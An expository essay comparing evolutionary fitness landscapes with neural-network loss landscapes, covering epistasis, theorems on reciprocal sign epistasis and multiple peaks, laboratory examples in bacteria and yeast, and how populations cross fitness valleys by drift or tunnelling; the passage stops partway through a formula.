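# Fitness valleys in evolution and loss landscapes in neural network training

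## Two landscapes and two ways of moving over them

Evolution by natural selection and the training of a neural network by gradient descent are both local searches. Each improves a system through many small changes, and neither can plan a route through worse versions to a much better one. What either process can build therefore depends on which designs are one small step apart and how well each performs. Together these define a surface that biologists call a fitness landscape and machine learning researchers call a loss landscape. Biologists have worried since the 1930s that populations get stuck on poor solutions, while people who train large networks have mostly stopped worrying about this problem.

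### Genotypes, mutations and fitness

A genotype is the hereditary information that a parent passes to its offspring. Mathematically, it is a string, which Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, write as L sites, each holding one symbol from an alphabet of size a. They call the symbol at a site an allele. In DNA the alphabet has four letters. A point mutation changes the allele at only one site. Fitness is the capacity to reproduce, which biologists usually measure as the mean number of offspring. The fitness landscape maps each genotype to its fitness, and genotypes one point mutation apart count as neighbours.

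This space is enormous, but no two points in it are very far apart. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, roughly 10⁶⁰². Each sequence has only 3,000 neighbours (three alternative letters at each of 1,000 sites), and no two sequences are more than 1,000 mutations apart. Hills on a map are a poor guide to this space. If each of L sites has just two alleles, the genotypes are the corners of an L-dimensional cube, the mutations are its edges, and no genotypes lie between the corners.

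A local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. An accessible path is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness, and the adaptive basin of a peak is the set of genotypes with an accessible path to it. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) points out in its glossary of the field that adaptive basins can overlap. One starting genotype may therefore have accessible paths to several peaks.

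A real population holds many genotypes at once. Theorists often simplify this by assuming strong selection and weak mutation, meaning that helpful mutations are so rare that each one dies out or spreads to every member of the population (fixation) before the next appears. As *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes, nearly every member then has the same genotype between fixations, so a single point on the landscape can represent the population, and that point moves from one genotype to a neighbouring one. Many theoretical results rely on this assumption, but it leaves out some important things, above all genetic drift. Drift is random change in gene frequencies, which is stronger in small populations and can spread harmful mutations.

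### Parameters, loss and slope

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. A language model's loss is high when it assigns low probability to the words that came next. The loss landscape maps each setting of the parameters to its loss, so lower points are better.

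Write θ for the list of all n parameters and f(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇f(θ), is a list of n slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope, over and over:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇f(θ(old))

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of training examples, which adds some noise to the steps.

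Where the gradient is zero, the rule gives no step. Such a point may be the bottom of a bowl, the top of a hill or something in between, and telling these apart requires the curvature. The Hessian, H, is the n-by-n table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes with parameter j. Near a point with zero gradient, a small move d changes the loss by about ½ dᵀHd. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, every small move raises the loss and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, the point is a saddle.

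The simplest saddle is f(x, y) = x² − y². At the origin both slopes are zero, and the Hessian is diagonal, with eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the loss rises along x and falls along y. A search that starts exactly at the origin stays there, but any small step along y sends it downhill. An eigenvalue near zero means the loss is nearly flat in that direction. A plateau is a whole region where performance hardly changes, and a search can spend a long time on one even though nothing blocks it.

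The off-diagonal entries describe interactions between parameters, where the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. Genes interact in much the same way. Biologists call this epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present.

### Random trials against a computed slope

Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and each is tested only when an organism carries it and leaves more or fewer descendants. A population needs at least 3,000 mutants to try every neighbour of that 1,000-letter gene, and it will still lose many of the good ones by chance. In a neural network, by contrast, a single calculation gives the slope for every parameter, even when there are billions, and gradient descent then adjusts them all together. Gradient descent can also take steps of any size, whereas a point mutation always changes one whole letter.

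A population has one advantage over a network in ordinary training because it occupies many points on its landscape at once, whereas the network occupies only one. Most of the population's members may sit on a peak while a few mutants live and breed lower on the slope, and one of their descendants may reach a fitness higher than the peak's.

Still, both searches use only local information. The gradient gives the slope at the current setting precisely, but it contains nothing about what lies past the next rise. A population's mutants sample only genotypes within a mutation or so of existing ones.

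### Why "valley" is a treacherous word

"Valley" has opposite connotations in the two fields because high fitness is desirable and high loss is not. A population climbs the fitness landscape, so a valley is the low-fitness region between it and a higher peak. In neural network training, the engineer hopes to end up in a valley, since training descends the loss landscape.

"Barrier" is a neutral term for a stretch of worse performance between two good solutions, whether a dip in fitness or a rise in loss. The term also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. There, a reward landscape maps the parameters of the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to the reward it can expect, and higher is better, as with fitness. "Fitness valley" refers only to the biological case, a barrier in a fitness landscape where the intermediate genotypes are less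 fit than those at both ends. On any of these surfaces, a local optimum is a point that no small step can improve.

Whether a barrier separates two solutions depends on the route between them. The straight line between two good networks may cross a ridge of high loss while a curved path between them stays low throughout. To show that a local search cannot get from one solution to another, one has to show that every available route gets worse somewhere, not just one.

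### Wright's peaks and Fisher's saddles

The landscape picture comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright. In *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, Skipper and Dietrich (2012) describe how Wright, Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, the founders of theoretical population genetics, came to present their difficult mathematics in compact form at a genetics congress in 1932. Wright drew a contour map with plus signs for peaks and minus signs for valleys. In Wright's view, the landscape was hilly because genes interact, so an allele that helps in one combination is likely to do harm in another. He estimated that there were about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible gene combinations and 10⁸⁰⁰ peaks.

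In a passage quoted by Krug and Oros (2023) in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, Wright wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". But innumerable other peaks would be higher, with valleys in between, and selection alone gives a population no way down from its peak. Wright took the central problem of evolution to be how a species could keep finding its way from lower peaks to higher ones. His answer, the shifting balance theory, relied on drift in small, partly isolated populations to carry some of them across the valleys.

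Plutynski, in *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*, traces this worry to Wright's research on coat colour in guinea pigs, a trait that depends on many interacting genes, and to the experience of agricultural breeders, whose selection for traits such as the oil content of corn seemed to reach limits.

Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, had objected in a letter of May 1931, before the picture was in print. Peaks are easy to find in one dimension, where the ground has to fall away only on either side along a single line. In a thousand dimensions it has to fall away along every one of them, and a single rising direction turns the supposed peak into a saddle with a way up. If a fair coin decided whether the ground bends up or down in each direction, the chance that it bends down in all of them would be one in four for two directions, about one in a million for twenty, and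 less than one in 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand. The coin is only an illustration, because the curvatures of a real surface are not independent. Fisher expected a single peak with ridges running along it, on which mutation and selection would be enough. Wright partly conceded, replying that with more dimensions the chance of "a continuously upward path from one point to another increases".

Some of the dispute comes from the two men picturing different surfaces. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, observe that Wright used two definitions of the landscape, apparently without noticing how different they are. One gives the fitness of each genotype, which is the sense of "fitness landscape" defined above. The other gives the average fitness of a population for each set of allele frequencies. Because frequencies vary smoothly, only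 the second surface has slopes, curvatures and saddles in the ordinary mathematical sense. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) objects that Fisher's argument is about differentiable functions and does not account for genotypes being discrete.

I think part of the argument survives the objection, since a genotype with more neighbours must be fitter than more genotypes to count as a peak. But the probability that a given genotype is a peak does not determine how many peaks there are, and later counts on random landscapes showed that Wright and Fisher could both be right.

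Fisher is mistakenly remembered for thinking that the effects of genes simply add up. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that this reputation comes mostly from what Wright wrote about him. Both men thought that shifting combinations of interacting genes were central to evolution. They disagreed about whether drift in small populations was needed to shift them. Fisher held that selection that varies from year to year could also do it in large populations.

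### A good solution can exist and stay out of reach

A good solution can exist without a local search reaching it. This distinction underlies the disagreement and matters for everything a local search builds.

Krug and Oros draw a landscape small enough to check by hand. It has three sites, each with two alleles, 0 and 1. The fittest genotype is 111, and there is a lower peak at 100. A population that starts at 000 needs three mutations to reach 111, and they can occur in six orders. In four of these, fitness rises at every step. The other two begin with the first site and stop at 100, because all its neighbours are less fit.

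If the population chooses at random among its fitter neighbours at each step, it follows what Srivastava and colleagues call a random adaptive walk. One walk in three goes straight to the lower peak, 100, and others get there later. From 110, for instance, both 111 and 100 are uphill, and a walk can reach 100 by undoing an earlier mutation. Adding up the branches, exactly half of all walks end at 100 and half at 111, the best genotype, even though an accessible path leads to 111 from the start. Srivastava and colleagues reserve the word reachability for the probability that an adaptive walk from given starting conditions arrives at a given genotype. They argue that this is what biologists want to know, and that the usual measures of a landscape's shape, such as the number of peaks, are not in general a good guide to it.

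Whether a population can reach a fitter genotype also depends on which mutations are possible. Coyne and colleagues give the example of a single site with three alleles, P, Q and R, in rising order of fitness. If each could mutate into any other, a population would reach R from any starting allele. If Q and R cannot mutate into each other, and mutations are rare, a population that starts with P may fix Q first. It is then stuck, because it can only get to R by going back through P, which is less fit than Q. The fitness values are the same in both cases, so defining a landscape requires specifying which genotypes are neighbours.

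The same gap exists in neural networks. A programmer can often set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes some function exactly. This proves that a low-loss setting exists, but not that training from a random start would reach it. Training can also fail even when such a setting exists.

Arguments about the internal structure of organisms and networks often assume that if an arrangement would perform best and the process favours performance, the process will produce that arrangement. They leave out a premise about the intermediate stages. If a structure has two parts that are useless without each other, all of the benefit arrives with the second part. Until then, nothing favours keeping the first part unless it already serves another purpose, though it may also persist if it does no harm. This is true of organs and of circuits, which are groups of network components that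 together carry out an identifiable computation. Having only one part can also be worse than having neither, and in biology two mutations are enough to create this situation.

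## How interactions between mutations create fitness valleys

Suppose one site has allele a or A, another has b or B, and fitness is 1.00 for ab, 0.98 for Ab and aB, and 1.05 for AB. Each mutation alone lowers fitness by 2%, but the two together raise it by 5%. A population of ab organisms keeps producing Ab and aB mutants, but if selection is strong and mutations are rare, these die out before any of their descendants gains the second mutation, so the population stays at ab even though AB is fitter.

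The valley comes entirely from how mutations A and B interact. Each lowers fitness to 0.98 on its own but raises it from 0.98 to 1.05 when the other is already present.

### Four versions of the two-site landscape

We can produce every kind of interaction that matters here by changing only the fitness of the single mutants, so in each row below, ab stays at 1.00 and AB at 1.05.

| Interaction | Ab | aB | Effect of A (without B / with B) | Effect of B (without A / with A) | Uphill orders from ab to AB |
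|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 1.02 | 1.03 | +0.02 / +0.02 | +0.03 / +0.03 | Both |
| Magnitude epistasis | 1.01 | 1.01 | +0.01 / +0.04 | +0.01 / +0.04 | Both |
| Sign epistasis, one mutation only | 0.98 | 1.02 | −0.02 / +0.03 | +0.02 / +0.07 | B first |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 / +0.07 | −0.02 / +0.07 | Neither |

Magnitude epistasis changes the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction, so it blocks no paths. Sign epistasis makes a harmful mutation helpful or the reverse. If only A's effect changes sign, the population can still reach AB by gaining B first. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation reverses the sign of the other's effect, so the first mutation lowers fitness in either order.

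A strong interaction doesn't necessarily create a valley. The strength of an interaction is f(AB) − f(Ab) − f(aB) + f(ab), which is 0.09 in the last row. It is also 0.09 in a landscape where both single mutants have fitness 1.01 and AB has fitness 1.11, but there fitness increases at each step along both paths from ab to AB.

One-sided sign epistasis can lengthen a population's path to a peak, but on its own it can't trap the population below that peak. In the third row, a population at Ab can reach AB in one step. It can also lose A, gain B and then gain A again, with fitness rising from 0.98 to 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05. Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* that a landscape has uphill paths with reversals like this if and only if it has one-sided sign epistasis somewhere. They also prove that a landscape without reciprocal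 sign epistasis has only one peak, and that every genotype has a direct uphill path to it, meaning one that never undoes a mutation or passes through a third allele.

In reciprocal sign epistasis, whether each mutation is harmful or beneficial depends on the starting genotype. A population at Ab can improve its fitness by losing A or gaining B, but doing both produces aB, which is no fitter than Ab. If the population starts at ab instead, the same interaction appears as two mutations that are harmful alone but beneficial together.

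Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011) argue in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* that reciprocal sign epistasis follows from molecules having to fit specific partners. An RNA strand, for example, folds by pairing its bases, G with C and A with U. Replacing the G of a pair with C breaks the pair, and so does replacing the C with G, but making both changes restores it with the bases swapped. Ribeca and colleagues computed the folding stability of all 450,774 double mutants of a 317-base stretch of RNA from an insect virus. They found reciprocal sign epistasis in about 18% of the pairs of mutations they examined and one-sided sign epistasis in about 20%. In the small landscapes that experimenters had measured directly, the one-sided form was usually much more common than the reciprocal form, especially where epistasis was weak.

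### What several peaks require

Interactions among more than two sites are easier to understand when divided into squares. A square is the set of four genotypes that have neither, either one, or both of two mutations on a fixed background. The same two mutations form a different square on each background.

Poelwijk and colleagues proved that a landscape with more than one peak must contain at least one square with reciprocal sign epistasis. Their proof starts with the route between two peaks whose lowest point is highest. That lowest genotype and its two neighbours on the route are three corners of a square. If the fourth corner were fitter than the low point, a route through it would be better than the chosen one, which is already the best. So the fourth corner is also low, and the square has two high corners diagonally opposite each other with two low ones between them.

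Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, proved that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 squares with reciprocal sign epistasis. Their proof assumes two alleles per site and no neighbouring genotypes with exactly equal fitness. Riehl, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrences of Reciprocal Sign Epistasis in Single- and Multi-Peaked Theoretical Fitness Landscapes*, independently proved the same bound and showed that, for any number of peaks, some landscape has exactly this minimum.

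The converse of the theorem is false, because a landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis can have a single peak. Adding a third site to the example shows this. Genotypes with allele c keep the original four fitness values, and the other allele, C, raises each of them: abC has fitness 1.10, AbC and aBC have 1.12, and ABC has 1.15. The valley between abc and ABc remains, but abc is no longer a peak because C improves it. From abC, adding A and B in either order raises fitness at each step, so ABC is the only peak.

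Riehl and colleagues extend this construction. They begin with a landscape in which every square shows reciprocal sign epistasis and half of all genotypes are peaks. They then add a site whose new allele always increases fitness and leads into a second landscape with a single peak. Each old peak now has a fitter neighbour, so it is no longer a peak, but the old squares still show reciprocal sign epistasis. Repeating the step gives single-peaked landscapes in which, by their formula, about 81% of squares show reciprocal sign epistasis at 20 sites and 96% at 100. The share approaches 100% as more sites are added.

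Poelwijk and colleagues argued that no condition on local interactions can guarantee several peaks. However, Crona, Greene and Barlow proved in 2013, as Srivastava and colleagues report, that a landscape has at least two peaks if reciprocal sign epistasis occurs in it and one-sided sign epistasis occurs nowhere. This condition covers the whole landscape, so it is little help to an experimenter who has tested a few dozen pairs of mutations out of millions.

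The theorem also needs amending when some mutations have no effect on fitness. In another three-site example, abc has fitness 1.00, ABC has 1.05 and all six genotypes between them have 0.98. This landscape has two peaks separated by a valley, but no mutation switches from harmful to helpful within a single square, because the first mutation away from abc is harmful, the second neutral and the third helpful. Ivankov and Zorin (2026), in *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations*, show that reciprocal sign epistasis is then guaranteed only between composite mutations, which are groups of changes counted as one. If B and C count as a single change here, the genotypes abc, Abc, aBC and ABC have fitness 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 and 1.05, the same values as in the two-site example.

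This matters in the laboratory. If the six middle genotypes differed in fitness by one part in a million, the original theorem would apply, so the square would exist, but no fitness measurement would detect it. Ivankov and Zorin point out that experimental noise can make reciprocal sign epistasis undetectable in a landscape with several peaks.

### A resistance enzyme with few ways up

The best-known measurement of blocked paths concerns an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Five point mutations in its gene, four that change the protein and one outside the coding region, together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime by a factor of about 100,000. The five mutations could in principle occur in 5! = 120 orders. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, built versions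 of the gene with all 32 combinations of these mutations, put each version into *E. coli* and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand.

Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders, and some of these were much more likely than others. Half of all evolutionary runs followed just four paths when the researchers assumed that every available helpful mutation was equally likely to spread, and just two when they assumed that mutations with larger benefits spread more often.

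One pair of mutations shows why the order matters. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable. The original enzyme is already stable enough, so M182T alone doesn't help and may do slight harm. After G238S, M182T raises resistance about 23-fold.

These interactions did not trap the bacteria, because each of the 31 versions of the enzyme other than the best had at least one mutation that improved it. The landscape therefore had a single peak, and a population that kept climbing would always reach it. For example, neither A42G nor M182T alone gave the original enzyme a detectable benefit, though together they raised resistance about 16-fold. A population that could acquire only those two mutations would have had no beneficial first step, but one that could also acquire G238S could start with that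 mutation.

The figure of 18 depends on what counts as a blocked path. Weinreich and colleagues ruled out steps with no measurable effect as well as harmful ones, although genetic drift can sometimes carry a neutral mutation through a population. They also considered only these five mutations, although a real enzyme can mutate at many other sites. Both choices could have excluded usable paths. Still, it is striking that selection blocked most of the direct paths between the two enzymes even though the landscape had no traps.

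### Two yeast mutations that exclude each other

An experiment on baker's yeast provides an example of an actual valley, with a peak on either side. Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape*, studied a population that had grown asexually for 448 generations on scarce glucose. They sequenced the genomes of five well-adapted clones isolated at different times. Three had different mutations that cut short the gene *MTH1*. The other two had extra copies of *HXT6* and *HXT7*, neighbouring genes for proteins that carry glucose into the cell. No clone had both changes, nor did any of the 46 others tested from two points in the experiment.

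That might have been chance, so they crossed the mutants to combine the two mutations and competed the offspring against other strains. Either mutation alone made yeast fitter than the wild type on scarce glucose, but both together made it less fit than the wild type. This is the "helpful alone, harmful together" form of reciprocal sign epistasis. The single mutant with extra *HXT6* and *HXT7* copies was fitter than the one with the *MTH1* mutation, so a lineage that acquired the *MTH1* mutation first was on the lower peak.

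Kvitek and Sherlock suspect that the cell ends up with too many glucose transporters, since both changes increase their production, but they did not test this.

The population could switch from one change to the other without any lineage crossing the valley, because the two kinds of mutant had arisen separately and the fitter kind could replace the other. In the one subpopulation where the researchers followed both changes over time, the *MTH1* mutation spread for a while and then declined as yeast with the extra transporter genes took over.

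Kvitek and Sherlock found no other reciprocal sign epistasis among the pairs of helpful mutations they tested, and most pairs did better together than either mutation alone. The valley exists on the genetic backgrounds they tested, but they could not rule out that a third mutation would make the bad combination tolerable and so connect the two peaks. With two billion cells and roughly ten million new point mutations in each generation, such a mutation had many chances to arise, but 448 generations may be too short for the population to follow a long, indirect route.

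### Random landscapes with adjustable interactions

Building every combination of fifty mutations would require about 10¹⁵ strains, far more than anyone can make, so theorists generate random landscapes and compare them with the small ones that experimenters can measure. They often use one of three models.

In the House-of-Cards model, each genotype gets a random fitness that is independent of all the others, so a parent's fitness doesn't help predict its mutants' fitness. With L sites and two alleles at each, a genotype has L neighbours and is a peak if it is fitter than all of them, which has probability 1/(L + 1). At 20 sites, only about one genotype in 21 is a peak, but there are about a million genotypes and so about 50,000 peaks. Fisher could therefore be right that peaks are rare among genotypes, and Wright that there are many of them.

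In this model, the second-fittest corner of a square is equally likely to be any of the three corners other than the fittest. A third of the time, it is diagonally opposite the fittest, and the square has reciprocal sign epistasis. The remaining squares divide equally between one-sided sign epistasis and no sign epistasis.

In the NK model, each of the N sites (L above) interacts with K others, and K can be adjusted. Each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own allele and those of its K partners. The contribution is taken from a table of random numbers, which has 2ᴷ⁺¹ entries when there are two alleles. Fitness is the sum of these contributions. With K = 0, the sites are independent and there is one peak. With K = N − 1, every site interacts with every other, and the model becomes House of Cards.

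The Rough Mount Fuji model adds randomness to a smooth mountain:

f(g) = −c · d(g, g₀) + η(g)

Here g₀ is a reference genotype, d is the number of sites at which g differs from it, c is the steepness of the slope and η(g) is a random number drawn separately for each genotype. Ribeca and colleagues analysed the case where η is drawn uniformly from a fixed range. Sign epistasis disappears once c is as large as the width of that range. At half that steepness, about 27% of squares show one-sided sign epistasis and only 8% show the reciprocal kind, compared with a third for each on a House of Cards landscape. A moderate overall slope thus removes most of the two-site valleys but leaves most of the one-sided reversals.

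In the summary by Srivastava and colleagues, most small measured landscapes fall between purely additive and purely random. The models differ more in how often a climbing population reaches a high peak than you would expect from their numbers of peaks.

### A single peak can be too far away

A landscape with no reciprocal sign epistasis has one peak. With 120 two-allele sites, there is always a direct path to it of at most 120 helpful mutations, but a population may take a longer one. Selection spreads whichever mutations help now, and with one-sided sign epistasis these may include reversals of mutations that the population will need again later.

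*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) applies theoretical computer science to this problem. Some of its landscapes have a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, yet a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of sites. Paths can become this long when detours contain further detours. If every two sites added to a landscape doubled the length of the walk, 120 sites would give 2⁶⁰ steps, about 10¹⁸. For one landscape with 120 sites, Kaznatcheev calculates that a population fixing a new mutation every second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang. Choosing at random among the helpful mutations does not always help, because Matoušek and Szabó (2006) described single-peaked landscapes on which random adaptive walks also take too long.

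Unlike a population stuck at a valley, this one gains fitness at every step, but it doesn't reach a peak in any realistic amount of time. Kaznatcheev sees this as a way for evolution to stay open-ended on a landscape with a finite number of genotypes.

It is unknown whether any of this happens in nature. Proving that some landscapes are this hard doesn't establish how common they are in nature, and Kaznatcheev leaves that as an open empirical question while proposing candidates, from single genes to animals that learn. The experiments described above could hardly have settled it, because an uphill path can't visit the same genotype twice, so a path through a landscape of 32 genotypes has at most 31 steps. Srivastava and colleagues are wary of drawing biological conclusions because computer scientists devised these models while looking for fast search algorithms, and the models leave out most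 of what real populations do.

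## How populations cross a valley: drift, tunnelling and subdivision

In the two-site landscape with a valley, a population of ab organisms stays at ab only if selection removes every Ab and aB mutant line before it takes over the population or gains the second mutation. In a small population, a harmful mutation sometimes spreads to every member by chance. In a large one, so many harmful mutants are born that one of them may gain the second mutation before its line dies out. Populations of intermediate size are the least likely to cross the valley, because harmful mutations rarely spread through them by chance and they produce too few mutants for one to be likely to gain the second mutation.

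Most of the theory here concerns asexual organisms such as bacteria, where a single lineage has to gain both mutations. In sexual species, recombination (the reshuffling of the parents' genes in their offspring) can bring the two mutations together, but it can also separate them.

### Fixing a harmful mutation by drift

Suppose one mutant appears in a population of N haploid organisms, which carry a single copy of each gene. If its fitness differs from everyone else's by s, the probability that its descendants eventually take over is

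P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

This is the standard formula, in the form used by Ochs and Desai (2015) in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*. For a helpful mutation in a large population, the probability of fixation is about 2s, so a mutant with a 1% advantage still dies out about 98 times in 100. For a neutral mutation, the probability is 1/N, since each of the N organisms is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

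For a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% (s = −0.01), the formula gives a fixation probability of about 0.003 when N = 100, roughly a third of the probability for a neutral mutation. When N = 1,000, it gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is about 76 million times lower.

The cause is the exponent 2Ns, whose magnitude rises from 2 to 20 as the population grows from 100 to 1,000. A larger population also produces more mutants, but only in proportion to N, while each mutant's chance of taking over falls exponentially. If the mutation arises once in 100,000 births, the wait for a mutant that will take over is about 300,000 generations in a population of 100 and more than two trillion in a population of 1,000.

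Fixing the harmful mutation only gets the population to the bottom of the valley. With the fitness values used earlier and equal mutation rates, a population at Ab goes on to AB about three-quarters of the time and otherwise loses A, returning to its starting genotype.

Fitness differences among genetically identical organisms can help drift carry a population across a valley. Cells with the same genes divide at different speeds, and some of the causes, such as chemical marks on the DNA, pass to daughter cells for many divisions. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, simulated populations of 100 cells facing a valley 5% deep. When the variation lasted more than about ten generations, the populations crossed faster because they fixed the harmful mutation more often. This is probably because the mutation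 sometimes arises in an unusually fit cell, whose descendants inherit enough of its advantage to offset the harm. In populations of thousands of cells, the effect hardly matters because another route is quicker.

### Tunnelling, step by step

The other route is stochastic tunnelling, in which the second mutation arises while the first is still rare. The harmful mutant never takes over, and the population's average fitness need not fall noticeably.

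*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) explains the process by following the descendants of a single mutant. When the first mutation is neutral, most such lineages die out within a few generations, and the chance that one lasts T generations is about 1/T. A lineage that lasts that long has grown to about T members by then. It has had about T² opportunities to gain the second mutation, one for each member in each generation.

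The second mutation occurs at rate μ₁, and the double mutant has advantage s. Each opportunity produces a double mutant with probability μ₁, and the double mutant escapes early extinction with probability about s. (The formula above would give 2s, but in the model of Weissman and colleagues births and deaths happen at random moments, which makes the fate of a small line more uncertain.) So a line needs about 1/(μ₁s) opportunities to produce a double mutant that escapes early extinction. To get that many, it must last about 1/√(μ₁s) generations, which happens with probability about √(μ₁s).

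If the first mutation lowers fitness by δ, its lineage behaves almost as if it were neutral while it is small, but selection keeps it from growing much beyond 1/δ individuals. The lineage therefore has at most about 1/δ² opportunities to acquire the second mutation. Its chance of reaching 1/δ individuals is about δ, and if it does, its chance of producing a successful double mutant is about μ₁s/δ². The overall chance that the lineage produces a successful double mutant is therefore about μ₁s/δ.

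The remaining ingredient is how often single mutants arise, which is Nμ₀ times per generation if μ₀ is the rate of the first mutation. The rate at which the population crosses the valley is then

- Nμ₀√(μ₁s) per generation when δ is far below 2√(μ₁s)
- Nμ₀μ₁s/δ per generation when δ is far above 2√(μ₁s)

The expression for small costs holds only while Nμ₀ is below 1. In bigger populations, several promising lines exist at once and compete.

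For tunnelling, the first mutation counts as "neutral" if the second is likely to arrive before selection has had time to act on the first, whatever the population size. If N = 100,000, δ = 0.0002, μ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.1, then 2Nδ is 40, and by the fixation formula the first mutation has practically no chance of taking over. It is still effectively neutral for tunnelling, because δ is far below 2√(μ₁s), which is about 0.006.

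Tunnelling becomes the more likely route once N exceeds a threshold. For a nearly neutral first mutation, the threshold is about 1/√(μ₁s). For a clearly harmful one, it is about

(1/δ) ln(δ²/(μ₁s))

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak worked out the probability of tunnelling in large populations in 2004. Weinreich and Chao's *Rapid Evolutionary Escape by Large Populations from Local Fitness Peaks Is Likely in Nature* (2005) derived the rate and the threshold for strongly harmful intermediates. Weissman and colleagues later recovered both sets of results as special cases of their theory.

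One of the cases that they simulated has μ₀ = 10⁻⁵, μ₁ = 10⁻⁶, a cost of 0.7% and a final advantage of 10%. The threshold is then a population of about 900. Their formulas give these average waiting times, if the first mutation never reverts:

| Population size | Main route across | Generations until the double mutant spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Drift fixes the first mutation | About 240,000 |
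| 1,000 | Either | About 5 million |
| 10,000 | Tunnelling | About 700,000 |
| 100,000 | Tunnelling | About 70,000 |

The wait is longest near the threshold. In their simulations, the waiting times agreed closely with the theory on both sides of it.

### Wide valleys

Some adaptations need three or more mutations that are useless or harmful until the last one arrives. When the intermediates are harmful, each extra step multiplies the chance of success by μ/δ, where μ is the mutation rate and δ is the intermediate's fitness disadvantage. With a typical mutation rate of 10⁻⁶ and a disadvantage of 0.7%, needing a third mutation makes the crossing about 7,000 times less likely, which is a severe reduction but smaller than the millionfold one that the mutation rate alone would suggest.

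If the intermediates are neutral, requiring a third mutation lowers the chance of crossing surprisingly little. It multiplies the chance by (μ/s)^(1/4), which is about 1/18 for a mutation rate μ of 10⁻⁶ and a final advantage s of 10%. The reduction is small because a line that happens to drift to a large size produces many double mutants, and one of those may go on to produce the third mutation. But the population must be large enough that such a line is still a small minority, which here means well over 56,000 organisms. With more steps, the required population soon becomes enormous.

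So a broad flat stretch hinders a large population much less than a deep dip does. (Flat stretches can also join into neutral networks, which offer a way around a valley.)

### Does tunnelling happen in nature?

Some of the better evidence comes from the paired bases of RNA, where swapping the two bases of a pair means crossing a small valley. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (Nelson and Grishin, 2019) describes an analysis by Meer and colleagues of such swaps in transfer RNA from the mitochondria of mammals. (Transfer RNAs are small molecules used in building proteins, and mitochondria are cell compartments with their own DNA.) Meer and colleagues estimated that some swaps had crossed valleys with 2Ns around 50, where s is now the depth of the valley. That is at least ten times deeper than expected if the harmful mutation had to become fixed before it was repaired.

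Nelson and Grishin asked whether whole genes do the same. They simulated proteins of up to 16 amino acids, computed fitness from how reliably each protein folded, and recorded the complete ancestry of every gene. Over the equivalent of about six million years, roughly 3% of the sampled genes had crossed a valley with 2Ns of about 28 or more. By extrapolation, they estimated that this share would be about 10% for genes twice as long.

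This is weaker support than it looks, because in the deepest crossings the second mutation mostly changed the damaged site back to an amino acid similar to the original. The gene crossed a valley but ended close to where it started, so these crossings provide little evidence about the chance of reaching a distant peak. Nelson and Grishin note that even in transfer RNA, repair seems to happen more often indirectly than by restoring the broken pair.

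### When a population crosses although it could climb

A population is usually not exactly on a fitness peak, so some beneficial mutation is available. The question is then whether the population ever crosses a valley when it could go uphill instead.

Ochs and Desai model a race between two evolutionary paths. A population can gain a mutation u with an immediate advantage, or it can go through a harmful intermediate to a double mutant v with a larger advantage. Combining u with either valley mutation is very harmful, so the population ends up with u or v but not both. The valley path is open only until u spreads through the population, because u then replaces the original genotype from which that path starts.

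In one example, every mutation arises at a rate of 10⁻⁵, u gives an advantage of 2%, the intermediate has a disadvantage of 1% and v gives an advantage of 7%. In a population of 100, their formulas give about a 6% chance of ending with v, because drift occasionally fixes the intermediate. In a population of 1,000, the chance is well under 1%. It stays low over a wide range of larger populations and reaches one half only at about 1.8 million.

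Large populations do better for two reasons. They produce more double mutants, and the uphill mutation needs time to spread from one organism to all of them. During that time the original genotype is still producing intermediates. For populations so large that every single mutation arises in nearly every generation, Ochs and Desai find

P(v wins) = 1 − e^(−2NΓ)

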